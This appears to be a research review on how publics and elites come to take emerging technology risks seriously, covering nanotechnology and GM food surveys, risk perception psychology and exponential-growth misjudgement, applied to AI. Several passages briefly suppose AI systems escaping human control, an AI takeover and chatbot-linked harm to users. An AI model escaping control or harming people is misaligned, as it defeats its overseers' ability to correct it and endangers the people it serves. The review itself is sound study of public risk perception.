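# How the public and elites come to take the risks of emerging technologies seriously

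## What it takes for a society to take a new technology's risks seriously

An emerging technology is one whose main effects, good or bad, have not yet happened or have not been measured. Scientists and campaigners often warn about such technologies before any accident has occurred, and most people who hear the warnings know little about the technology. Some warnings lead to laws or research budgets, but many have no effect. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, never became the controversy that many expected, but advanced artificial intelligence (AI) became a mass concern in 2026.

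"Taking a risk seriously" covers four things that need separate names. Awareness means having heard of a technology or risk and being able to say roughly what it is. Concern means saying, when asked, that the risk is worrying. Salience is how easily an issue comes to mind and how it ranks against other issues. Action is whatever people then do, from writing a letter to passing a law.

Suppose a bus driver has read that laboratories can order synthetic DNA by post, and that somebody might use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. He can explain this to a friend, so he is aware of the risk. When a pollster asks whether it worries him, he answers "very much", so he is concerned. But when the pollster asked him earlier in the interview to name the country's most important problems, he talked about rent and hospital waiting times and didn't think of the virus. He has never raised it with a politician.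 A candidate who knew all his answers would still have little reason to mention the subject.

Survey measures of public awareness and concern are less reliable than they look. Most nanotechnology surveys let people rate their own awareness, and few tested it, as Besley (2010) noted in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*. Measures of concern are unreliable because people will answer questions they have never thought about. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (PUS is the public understanding of science), point to a long line of political research, starting with Philip Converse in the 1960s, in which many uninformed respondents answered questions about the issues of the day more or less at random. Critics replied that clumsy measurement explained part of this. Either way, a high figure for concern doesn't show that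 people were concerned before they were polled.

The four also don't arrive in a fixed order. Nuclear power came first, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 kept people afraid of it long after it had become an ordinary source of electricity. With recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, scientists acted before the public was widely concerned. In the early 1970s a committee of American scientists called for a voluntary pause on some of their own field's experiments, and the Asilomar conference followed in 1975. Genetically modified (GM) food set off a long public fight in Britain, but the government did not hold a national debate about it until 2003. A year later the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, called for a debate on nanotechnology before positions hardened, and the fight it hoped to prevent never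 happened. More recently, companies released AI to the public faster than governments could write policy for it.

### Why timing matters

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, its makers can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

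*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why a technology becomes harder to control over time. Many harms only show up once people use the technology at scale. By then, firms have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it, so both have reasons to defend it. The benefits also tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms are often delayed and spread thinly over everyone. So in the early period, when a warning could do the most good, promoters can point to definite benefits, but the people giving the warning mostly can't point to definite harms.

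Societies can sometimes control a technology's risks, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. The same article sorts the record of the past few decades into easier and harder cases. A new engine is an easier case, because it burns fuel and gives off pollutants that chemists already understand, and regulators can therefore predict much of the damage. The harder cases include technologies that do harm by a previously unknown mechanism, technologies whose effects depend on how people and politicians respond, and broad capabilities that are difficult to define. Advanced AI looks like a hard case on at least two of these counts, since it is a very general capability and much of the harm depends on what people do with it.

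Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology, yet the *UCLA Law Review* article counts it as a success of risk management. Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected death toll is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, with roughly 4,000 further deaths projected from cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article credits part of nuclear power's safety record to nearly everyone agreeing that the plants needed strict control. If so, the early alarm helped to bring about the safety that now makes it look excessive. The death toll alone can't show whether the alarm was overblown or helped make the plants safe, and the same problem arises with any warning that people heed.

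Much of Collingridge's work is about how to escape his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite it and seldom engage with the rest of what he wrote. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and stopping any one technology from becoming too entrenched to reverse. Many small units, for instance, are easier to change later than a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two more recent proposals: writing rules flexible enough to change as knowledge improves, and trying to predict early which futures a technology might bring.

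A new technology's risks are hard to demonstrate early and hard to control once it is widely used. AI already presents both sides of this dilemma. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely. Other risks are still hypothetical, such as existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Anyone who warns about these is asking people to make sacrifices now on evidence that is bound to be incomplete.

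### The deficit model

For a long time, scientists thought the public disagreed with them about technology because people didn't know enough. According to this view, which researchers call the deficit model, resistance to things like nuclear power or genetic engineering rests on ignorance, superstition and fear, and people who understood the science would come to roughly agree with the experts.

The model developed alongside surveys that tested the public's knowledge of science. The US National Science Foundation ran regular surveys of Americans from the 1970s, and later surveys in many countries asked people whether statements such as "electrons are smaller than atoms" were true or false. Respondents scored poorly. In a 1985 Royal Society report, a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer told scientists that promoting public understanding of science was part of their professional duty,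 and many education projects followed.

If the model were right, people who did well on the quiz should be clearly more favourable to science and its products. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 193 national surveys from 40 countries. It used the raw data from each survey to estimate how strongly knowledge was associated with favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and level of education. When the results were pooled, people who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge were on average 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable.

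That figure is tiny. Raising a whole population's scientific knowledge by one standard deviation would be extraordinarily hard, and it would barely shift opinion even if the link were entirely causal, which Allum and colleagues do not claim. The figure was higher, at 0.14, for attitudes to science in general. It was about zero for GM food, although a link reappeared when the quiz covered biology and genetics, so knowledge close to the subject seems to matter more than general knowledge.

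The effect is small, but *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries. Bauer and colleagues offer a better account, in which knowledge makes opinions firmer without reliably pushing them in one direction. Well-informed people disagree with each other more than uninformed people do, and their views, whether for or against, are harder to change.

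Proponents of the deficit model wanted the public to worry less, and expected knowledge to have that effect. Many people who warn about AI also rely on knowledge to change attitudes, but they expect the public to become alarmed once it understands what the experts understand. The quiz results don't support this expectation, since the small link they show is between knowledge and approval. But they don't refute it either, because knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms doesn't help anyone judge the dangers of a particular machine. *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, a 2026 commentary by Besley and Yeo, similarly argues that researchers have shown only that one type of textbook knowledge has a weak effect. Besley and Yeo see substantial evidence that well-designed messages can change beliefs and feelings, even through one-way communication, if the messages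 address risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, what the listener is able to do, and whether the speaker deserves trust.

This seems right, and it narrows the case against the deficit model a good deal. The model's mistake is to assume that facts lead everyone to the same conclusion. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) argue in *The lure of rationality* that this assumption survives partly because scientists' training leaves them believing that audiences process information the way scientists are supposed to.

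### Bringing the public in earlier

The rival approach, public engagement, locates the deficit in the institutions, as the sociologist Brian Wynne did. Scientists who think the public is ignorant don't trust it. The public notices and distrusts them in return, and the next poor survey result then seems to prove the scientists right. By 2000, after the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease") and during the GM dispute, a House of Lords committee was calling for dialogue instead of instruction.

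In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argued that public dialogue would not be enough if it came too late. Britain's 2003 debate on GM crops took place after companies and government had made their main commitments, so the public had little left to decide. Wilsdon and Willis wanted to involve the public "upstream", while researchers and funders are still choosing what to build. Nanotechnology looked like a chance to try this, since much of the research was about as far along as biotechnology had been around 1980.

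This directly addresses one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change early on. It helps less with the other half, that its harms are hard to foresee at that stage, because a panel of citizens can't foresee harms that scientists can't. Wilsdon and Willis replied that officials keep reducing the discussion to whether a technology is safe, while the public also asks who owns it, who benefits, and who will take charge if something unexpected happens. People can start on those questions without a forecast. This is a good reply, but it works better for ownership and purpose than for deciding how much to spend on guarding against a catastrophe of unknown probability.

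The record of early engagement is thin. In 1994 a panel of British citizens spent three days questioning experts on plant biotechnology, but nobody had arranged for their conclusions to reach policy. Wilsdon and Willis admit that most earlier attempts, except Dutch technology assessment, had the same fault. The British government wanted early debate partly so that public scepticism would not hold technologies back later, which is a different aim from letting the public choose. The think tank Demos soon lost some of its confidence. *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a blog post on its follow-up pamphlet, describes the pamphlet as much more uncertain in tone.

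The underlying disagreement is about what communication is for. In the deficit model, its purpose is to inform people, and agreement should follow by itself. Persuaders try to change a particular belief or behaviour and judge a message by whether it does. Supporters of engagement want people to share in the decision, so they ask whether the decision could have come out differently. The GM debate of 2003 showed that the public was far from convinced of the benefits of GM food, which was a failure for anyone hoping to persuade but a good result for supporters of engagement, provided the government acted on it. According to Bauer and colleagues, officials reacted either by complaining that environmental groups had too much influence on the process or by calling for more dialogue until the public had the "right" attitude.

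This choice is especially hard for people who warn of catastrophe, because they usually have a conclusion in mind and a process that truly shares the decision may reach a different one.

### Lay people and elites

The lay public consists of people with no professional knowledge of a technology and no special power over it. Elites are people whose position lets them shape decisions or opinion, such as politicians, officials, senior scientists, executives and editors. They don't always understand the technology themselves, and a minister may know no more about gene editing than her constituents do.

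The public and elites still come to concern by different routes. Lay people mostly hear about a new technology in the news or in conversation, can't check what the experts say, and have little to gain from a month of study, since one vote will hardly change the outcome. So they rely partly on other things to form a view. In the nanotechnology surveys that Besley reviewed, people's views were correlated with their trust in scientists, regulators and business, their general attitude to science, and their knowledge of the subject. A minister or chief executive can order a briefing, question its author, and sometimes act on the answer within weeks. She also hears from organised interests that stand to lose, and may be held personally responsible for a wrong decision.

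Few studies directly compare the public with elites, and those that do cover scientists rather than politicians or editors. In one European study that Besley describes, lay people's judgements of nanotechnology's risks depended on trust, the benefits they saw and their overall view of technology, while among scientists only trust mattered. The scientists all came from a single conference, so the finding may not apply to others. American surveys suggested that nanotechnology researchers might worry more than the public about effects on health and the environment, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

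Concern about a new technology can start with insiders or with the public. With recombinant DNA it started with insiders. The eleven men on the committee that called for the pause were all already working with the technique. With GM crops, insiders had largely stopped worrying by 1990. By then, the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff recalls in a passage quoted by Wilsdon and Willis, policy circles had come to treat the environmental questions as a matter for expert assessment and routine approval. The British public's objections came to a head years later.

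## How people judge a technology they know little about

Most people will say whether a technology is dangerous even if they know almost nothing about it. In the 1970s psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, began to study how people make this judgment. Engineers at the time usually measured risk in expected deaths per year. The psychologists suspected that lay people meant something broader by "risk" and looked for a way to measure it.

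### Dread and the unknown

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants rated each one on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, hazards that seemed new usually also seemed poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying ones, and found that two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards.

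Slovic described a larger version of this work, covering 81 hazards, in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Hazards score high on one factor, "dread", if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfairly distributed. They score high on the other, "unknown", if they seem new, invisible and poorly understood, and their harm is delayed. Dread mattered more for lay people's views on regulation. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths much more closely.

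Nuclear power scored high on both factors, especially dread. League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a panel of experts put it 20th.

Nanotechnology ought to score high on "unknown" because it works at a scale nobody can see and few everyday analogies help people picture it, as Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011) point out in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*. Its dread score depends on the application. In 2007, a Swiss team led by Michael Siegrist had 375 lay people and 46 experts rate 20 applications, and those that seemed more dreadful also seemed riskier. If dread makes people demand regulation, a technology that is mostly unfamiliar could exist for a long time before many people call for it to be regulated, as nanotechnology did.

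AI is harder to place, because the word covers both spam filters and systems that might one day escape human control. Few people dread spam filters, but an AI that humans couldn't control would probably score near the top of almost every scale, since it would be new, poorly understood, involuntary and possibly fatal to everyone. This is a guess based on how the scales are defined, not a measured rating. If it is right, two people who give different answers about "AI" may simply be thinking of different systems.

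Psychometric studies of risk mostly compare average ratings of different hazards. They can explain why nuclear power frightens people more than bicycles do, but not why it frightens some people and not others. They also can't easily separate cause from effect. People may fear a technology because it seems uncontrollable, or they may call it uncontrollable because they already dislike it.

### Judging by feeling

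Slovic and his colleagues later argued that people often dislike a technology before they judge its risks. They call the quick sense that something is good or bad "affect", and the affect heuristic is the habit of relying on that feeling instead of working through the risks and benefits separately.

People tend to rate the risk of a technology as low when they consider it beneficial. This is odd because risky technologies that survive in the real world tend to be useful, since people would otherwise give them up. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether a single feeling could be driving both ratings. When participants had to answer quickly, with less time for analysis, the inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings grew stronger. In another experiment, participants read a short text about only the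 risk or only the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. On the whole, people who read that the benefits were high rated the risk as lower, although they had read nothing about risk.

A company that talks only about its product's benefits can make the product seem safer without making any safety claim that a critic could check. Likewise, people who hear only about a technology's dangers may come to think it is less useful.

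In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans on whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad, and whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feeling predicted the answer to the second question better than anything else they measured, with a semi-partial correlation of 0.33 in size, against 0.16 for how much people had heard and 0.04 for sex. A semi-partial correlation is what remains of a link after allowing for the other factors. Its square gives the share of the differences between people that the factor explains by itself, which is about 11% for feeling. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two questions are close to being the same question and we should expect their answers to match.

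The same paper opens with a decision made by officials rather than voters. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American government body to regulate nanotechnology. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until a university proposed to build a laboratory there, and the city soon required firms to report how they would handle nanoparticles. Kahan and colleagues think this fits a judgement driven by feeling. It could equally be a sensible response to ignorance, since requiring reports is an easy way to find out more.

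People also rely on trust when they lack knowledge. In a study published in 2000, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk for hazards people knew little about, but that the link largely disappeared for hazards they knew more about. This is plausible, because someone who can't tell whether a sunscreen is safe has to decide whether to trust the people who approved it. But trust and liking are hard to separate in surveys, and people who like a technology may trust its makers for that reason.

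The trust Americans report also depends on the question they are asked. Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) found that only 44% had at least a fair amount of confidence in businesses to maximise the benefits and minimise the risks of new technology, compared with 57% to 59% for three federal agencies. Another national survey that year found that people trusted industry and university scientists far more than regulators as sources of information about nanotechnology. People can apparently believe what a company's scientists tell them without trusting the company to regulate itself.

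### What the nanotechnology surveys found

Nanotechnology is a good test case because pollsters reached people before most of them had heard of it. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, based at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, commissioned a poll of about 1,000 Americans every year from 2006. In 2006, 42% had heard nothing about nanotechnology. That share rose to 49% in 2008 and fell to 37% in 2009, according to Hart Research Associates' *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009). The share who had heard "a lot" or "some" was 30% in 2006 and 31% in 2009. It was still 31% in January 2013, according to trend figures in Hart Research's *Awareness & Impressions of Synthetic Biology* (2013).

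Results were similar in other countries. Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) pooled 22 studies from North America, Europe and Japan in a meta-analysis. In the 11 surveys with a comparable question, just over half of participants knew nothing about nanotechnology, though the share varied from 25% to 71% between surveys. Among people with an opinion, those who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered the rest by about three to one, but on average 44% said they weren't sure.

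Whether people appear to form instant opinions about a new technology depends on how the pollster asks. In Hart's 2007 poll on nanotechnology, 51% were unsure about the balance of risks and benefits, and another 25% thought the two would be about equal. In a survey by Kahan and colleagues a few months earlier, only 11% gave no opinion. But that survey first described nanotechnology in two sentences and then offered four answers that all took a side, so anyone unsure had to skip the question. This design probably produced much of the apparent readiness to judge, and Hart's poll seems a better guide to what people thought beforehand.

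The people who did answer despite knowing little may have relied on their general view of new technology. Pidgeon and colleagues report that participants in discussion groups in Britain and the United States seemed to apply a general idea that new technology usually benefits society. This would explain why opinion leaned towards benefits. It also fits the surveys Besley reviewed, in which views of nanotechnology were linked to general attitudes to science, and people with strong environmental values tended to be more negative.

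That goodwill didn't extend to every use. When Hart asked about food made with nanotechnology, only 7% said they would buy it. Another 62% wanted more information about health risks and benefits, and 29% said they wouldn't buy it. In one experiment Besley reviews, people found food with a health benefit from nanotechnology less attractive than unaltered food.

### Specialists and everyone else

Scientists had usually worried less than the public about nuclear power and GM food. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) checked whether the same was true of nanotechnology. They put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and to 363 of the field's most cited scientists and engineers by post.

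The scientists were more optimistic than the public about nanotechnology's benefits and less worried about five of the seven risks on the list, including loss of privacy, loss of jobs and a new arms race. They were more worried about the other two. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), about 20% of scientists thought nanotechnology might bring new kinds of pollution, compared with 15% of the public, and over 30% thought it might harm human health, compared with 20% of the public. Scheufele and colleagues suggest that scientists had followed a debate about missing safety research that most newspapers barely covered. They add that nanotechnology might be the first emerging technology whose scientists had to explain to the public why people should worry more about it.

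An Australian study from a few years later found the opposite. In *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015) asked people in 2013 whether they agreed that manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to their health. Among the public, 66% agreed, compared with 27% of academics, 21% of government officials and 5% of business people. The last two figures are close to meaningless because they represent four of 19 officials and one of 21 business people. The samples of 1,355 members of the public and 301 academics were large enough to make the gap between those two groups believable.

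The two studies may disagree because they asked different specialists. Capon and colleagues drew on a nanotechnology network and an industry directory, and only about 2% of their academics worked in the category that included toxicology and social research. The largest group worked on nanomaterials themselves. The American team had picked scientists by how often others cited them, at a time when campaigners and regulators were arguing about safety. *Scientists versus Regulators*, a comparison of three expert groups, found that most people in each expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, but that nanotechnology's own scientists and engineers were the most convinced. The two studies also worded their questions differently. Someone can agree that a technology may lead to new health problems somewhere without calling it a risk to their own health.

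In Australia, whether people saw a risk in nanomaterials depended on how the materials were used as well as on who was asked. For food, 85% of the public and 55% of academics saw a risk, compared with 40% and 7% for tennis racquets and computers. The two groups disagreed widely about the amount of risk, but both worried more about what goes into the body. They may differ less in how they rank dangers than in how much danger they think counts as a risk.

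### The Kahan experiment

Surveys repeatedly found that people who had heard more about nanotechnology liked it more, which encouraged its supporters. In Hart's 2007 poll, 51% of those who had heard a lot thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 3% of those who had heard nothing (most of whom weren't sure). These results don't by themselves show that the rest of the public would come to favor nanotechnology as it learned more.

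Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues thought this got the causation wrong. They expected people to respond to information according to their cultural values, a tendency they call cultural cognition. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports their experiment in full, and a shorter version appeared in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

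The theory sorts people on two scales. Hierarchists are comfortable with a society in which rank, sex or class decides who gets what, and egalitarians are not. Individualists want people to look after themselves without interference, while communitarians want society to secure everyone's basic needs. Individualists have a motive to dismiss warnings about industry, because accepting them would justify restricting markets. Hierarchists tend to hear such warnings as attacks on the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians, who already blame commerce for inequality or selfishness, find the warnings easier to believe.

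The team recruited about 1,850 American adults from an online panel in December 2006 and measured their values with 30 questions. Around 1,500 then read only a neutral two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read, in random order, one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials, better medicine and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and invisible surveillance devices. Everyone then answered the same question on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks). Hart had asked the same people twice, so they could change their answer just to look open-minded. The team avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

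The information made no difference to the overall average, but it pulled the cultural groups apart:

| Group | Average with the description only | Average with benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |

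Without the extra paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were if anything slightly keener on nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists. With them, they were clearly less keen.

The experiment also cast doubt on the idea that familiarity leads to approval. Among people who read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought the benefits outweighed the risks, against 47% of those who weren't. But those familiar with it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, pornography and gay marriage, and hearing about nanotechnology can't have caused that. Braman and colleagues concluded that a general outlook, particularly individualism, led some people both to worry less about risks and to read about new technology. People who had known little about nanotechnology became no more favourable on average when they received the information.

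### How much weight it can bear

The experiment is well designed and its argument about familiarity is convincing, but the evidence for polarisation is weaker. The largest shifts between cultural groups were 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. The 350 informed people were also split into four groups, which averaged fewer than a hundred people each.

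The table also doesn't show the two opposed camps that the word "polarised" suggests. The middle of the scale is 2.5. Egalitarian communitarians still leaned towards benefits after reading about the risks, though less than before. Hierarchical communitarians ended up the most negative of the four groups, which suggests that the split between individualists and communitarians accounted for most of the difference between the groups. Race mattered at least as much as culture. Black respondents who read the information averaged 2.02, against 2.32 for those who did not, while white respondents who read it averaged slightly higher than those who did not.

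Other research supports the general idea that values shape what people take from information. Besley presents the experiment as a challenge to an analysis of Hart's 2006 data, in which men, Republicans and people with more education were the most likely to move from "don't know" to approval after hearing a description. The two results seem compatible, since in both the same text affected different kinds of people differently. Besley also cites an American survey in which religious people with relatively high knowledge still gave nanotechnology research little support. In later experiments on carbon nanotubes and GM food, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) found that facts shaped opinions no more than values and other background factors did, and that people interpreted new facts in a biased way once they had a clear opinion. These experiments did not replicate the comparison of cultural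 groups, but their results are consistent with it.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises two follow-up studies by Kahan's team. In one, people tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. Opinions came closer together when experts of every outlook appeared on both sides. In the other, the researchers described different uses of nanotechnology before giving people the balanced information. Mentioning consumer goods pushed individualists towards benefits and egalitarians towards risks, and mentioning pollution monitoring did the reverse. Describing profitable devices for cleaning up the environment did not bring the groups together, though the researchers had hoped these would appeal to everybody. Describing nanotechnology as a defence against frightening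 things such as arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons made people think it riskier. Their fear of these threats seems to have spread to the remedy, as the affect heuristic would predict.

### Does more awareness bring concern or support?

In surveys, people who are more aware of a technology tend to support it more. In Australia, for example, the people most familiar with nanotechnology saw the least risk. But these surveys compare different people at one moment, so they can't show that awareness causes support, and the Kahan experiment gives good reason to think that the enthusiasts sought out information. The correlation is also inconsistent. In the studies Besley reviews, people who said they had heard more about nanotechnology were often slightly more positive, but scores on tests of nanotechnology knowledge often did not predict people's views once the analysis accounted for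 other factors.

Hart's polls come closer to showing the effect of information, because Hart asked people for their view before and after giving them a description. The results partly support the opposite claim, that awareness brings concern. In 2007 the share of all adults who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits rose from 6% to 22%, while the share expecting more benefit rose from 18% to 30%. Among people who had heard nothing before, the shift leaned much more toward risk, with "more risk" rising from 4% to 31% and "more benefit" from 3% to 17%. In 2009, after a short description of synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms, "more risk" similarly rose from 19% to 35% and "more benefit" from 18% to 25%.

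Yet Kahan's team used the same two nanotechnology paragraphs as Hart's poll, and in the experiment they produced no average shift towards risk, even among people unfamiliar with the technology. Part of the difference must be that Hart let people start from "not sure". Someone who has never heard of a technology can't be worried about it, so a paragraph listing its dangers can move her only towards worry. A respondent who hears about surveillance devices and is then asked the question again may also guess that the pollster expects a new answer.

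People still reach different judgments after longer exposure to a technology. Pidgeon and colleagues describe a review of 18 projects in Europe and North America in which members of the public discussed nanotechnology at length. Participants in some projects stayed positive after hours of discussion, while those in others remained ambivalent however much they learned. Much of their doubt was about whether government and industry would act in the public's interest. *Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift*, a study that followed a panel of American citizens over time, likewise found that their views diverged from experts' views mainly on risks to society.

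So neither claim holds as a general rule. People who had no opinion form one when they are given information, and which opinion they form depends on what the information is about, who they are and how they already feel. A campaigner who wants to spread concern should expect a balanced account to alarm some people and reassure others, and shouldn't conclude much from the fact that today's best-informed people are calm.

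In 2009 Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was likely to provoke bitter public conflict, as nuclear power and GM food had, though they didn't think this was inevitable. The conflict never came, but that doesn't refute the theory, because their forecast assumed that nanotechnology would become better known. Four years later, about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about it, the same share as before.

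## Why risks without precedent are hard to grasp

Few people worried about nanotechnology, partly because few had heard much about it. But even people who know about a possible catastrophe may not feel that it could happen if it never has. Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this, mostly based on experiments with less extreme subjects, such as lists of names, drowning birds and epidemics.

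Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to study the risks of AI, brought this research into the debate about AI. His 2008 essay *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* appeared in an academic book on global catastrophes, alongside his chapter on AI. In the essay he reviewed the classic experiments on human judgement and considered how the same errors would affect people's thinking about human extinction. He had noticed that people who would never hurt a child could hear about the end of humanity and say that perhaps the species didn't deserve to survive. He suspected that when a disaster is large enough, people stop thinking about deaths and respond as they would to a story.

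### No cases to remember

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names in which one sex had slightly fewer names but more famous ones. Of the 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly said there were more names of the sex with the famous names.

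Judging risks by the examples we remember works tolerably well for car crashes, which most people have seen or heard about. It works badly for new technologies, because people have no examples to remember and so feel safe. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions the argument that availability leads people to neglect both new kinds of risk and very large catastrophes. Yudkowsky gave the example of people who live on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Many don't buy insurance even when the government subsidises it.

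There is some evidence that people pay more attention to AI risks when the harm has already happened and is easy to picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked what people typed into search engines. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through 2023, the year prominent scientists and executives signed a statement that AI might cause extinction. They picked up in late August 2025, after newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots, a harm that parents could picture. But searches also follow the volume of news, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

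The main reason to doubt the availability explanation is that people don't treat unprecedented disasters as impossible. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people how likely humanity was to die out within about a century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, compared with 6% in an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. People handle probabilities badly and their answers shift with the wording, so these figures are unreliable, but they are well above zero.

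Films such as *The Terminator* may make AI risk easier to grasp, since they give people something to picture when history doesn't. But Yudkowsky warns in his essay that each detail added to a story makes it less probable, since one more thing has to come true, yet often makes it *feel* more probable. A vivid account of an AI takeover could therefore lead people to overestimate the risk, just as other biases can make them complacent.

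### Growth that outruns intuition

Many warnings about AI depend on a forecast of fast growth, in which a system that is harmless today becomes dangerous within a few years. Suppose an AI system can do jobs that take a person one hour, and the length of job it can manage doubles every six months. After five years and ten doublings, it can do jobs of 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Someone who saw the first improvement, from one hour to two, and expected another hour every six months would predict 11 hours. Halfway through the five years, the system can manage only 32-hour jobs, about 3% of the final length.

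In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people continue a series that grows exponentially by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives a typical series, an index that rises from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. If the growth continues for another five years, the index reaches 22,026.

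People in the 1975 experiment saw that the numbers were multiplying but used far too small a multiplier. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, their answers fit a multiplier of αe^(βb). For most people β was about 0.2, so they perceived only about a fifth of the exponent. The other term, α, reflects a general willingness to name large numbers and was usually close to 1. In the example, the true multiplier is about 2.72. Someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 uses 1.22 instead, and predicts about 400 when the right answer is 22,026. When the numbers were shown as graphs, β fell to about 0.04, which gives a prediction of roughly 180.

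Seeing more data points doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. The estimates of students who saw seven were about a third as large as those of students who saw three, possibly because the steps between neighbouring numbers looked smaller. If this carries over to technology, someone who reads about every small improvement in AI may be worse at seeing the trend than someone who checks every few years.

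The Covid pandemic prompted researchers to repeat these tests. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), participants estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, starting from about a thousand. With growth of 26% a day, the answer is almost a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Other participants were told instead that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, and their median guess was 256,000. People did even worse at estimating the benefit of slowing the spread. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 986,000 cases, but the median guess was 8,600. So people who underestimate growth may also see little point in slowing it down.

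Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth is not enough to avoid the error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants underestimated case numbers even though more than 80% of them expected other people to do so. Practical help works better than awareness alone. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans thought the virus spread roughly linearly, and that correcting this increased their support for social distancing.

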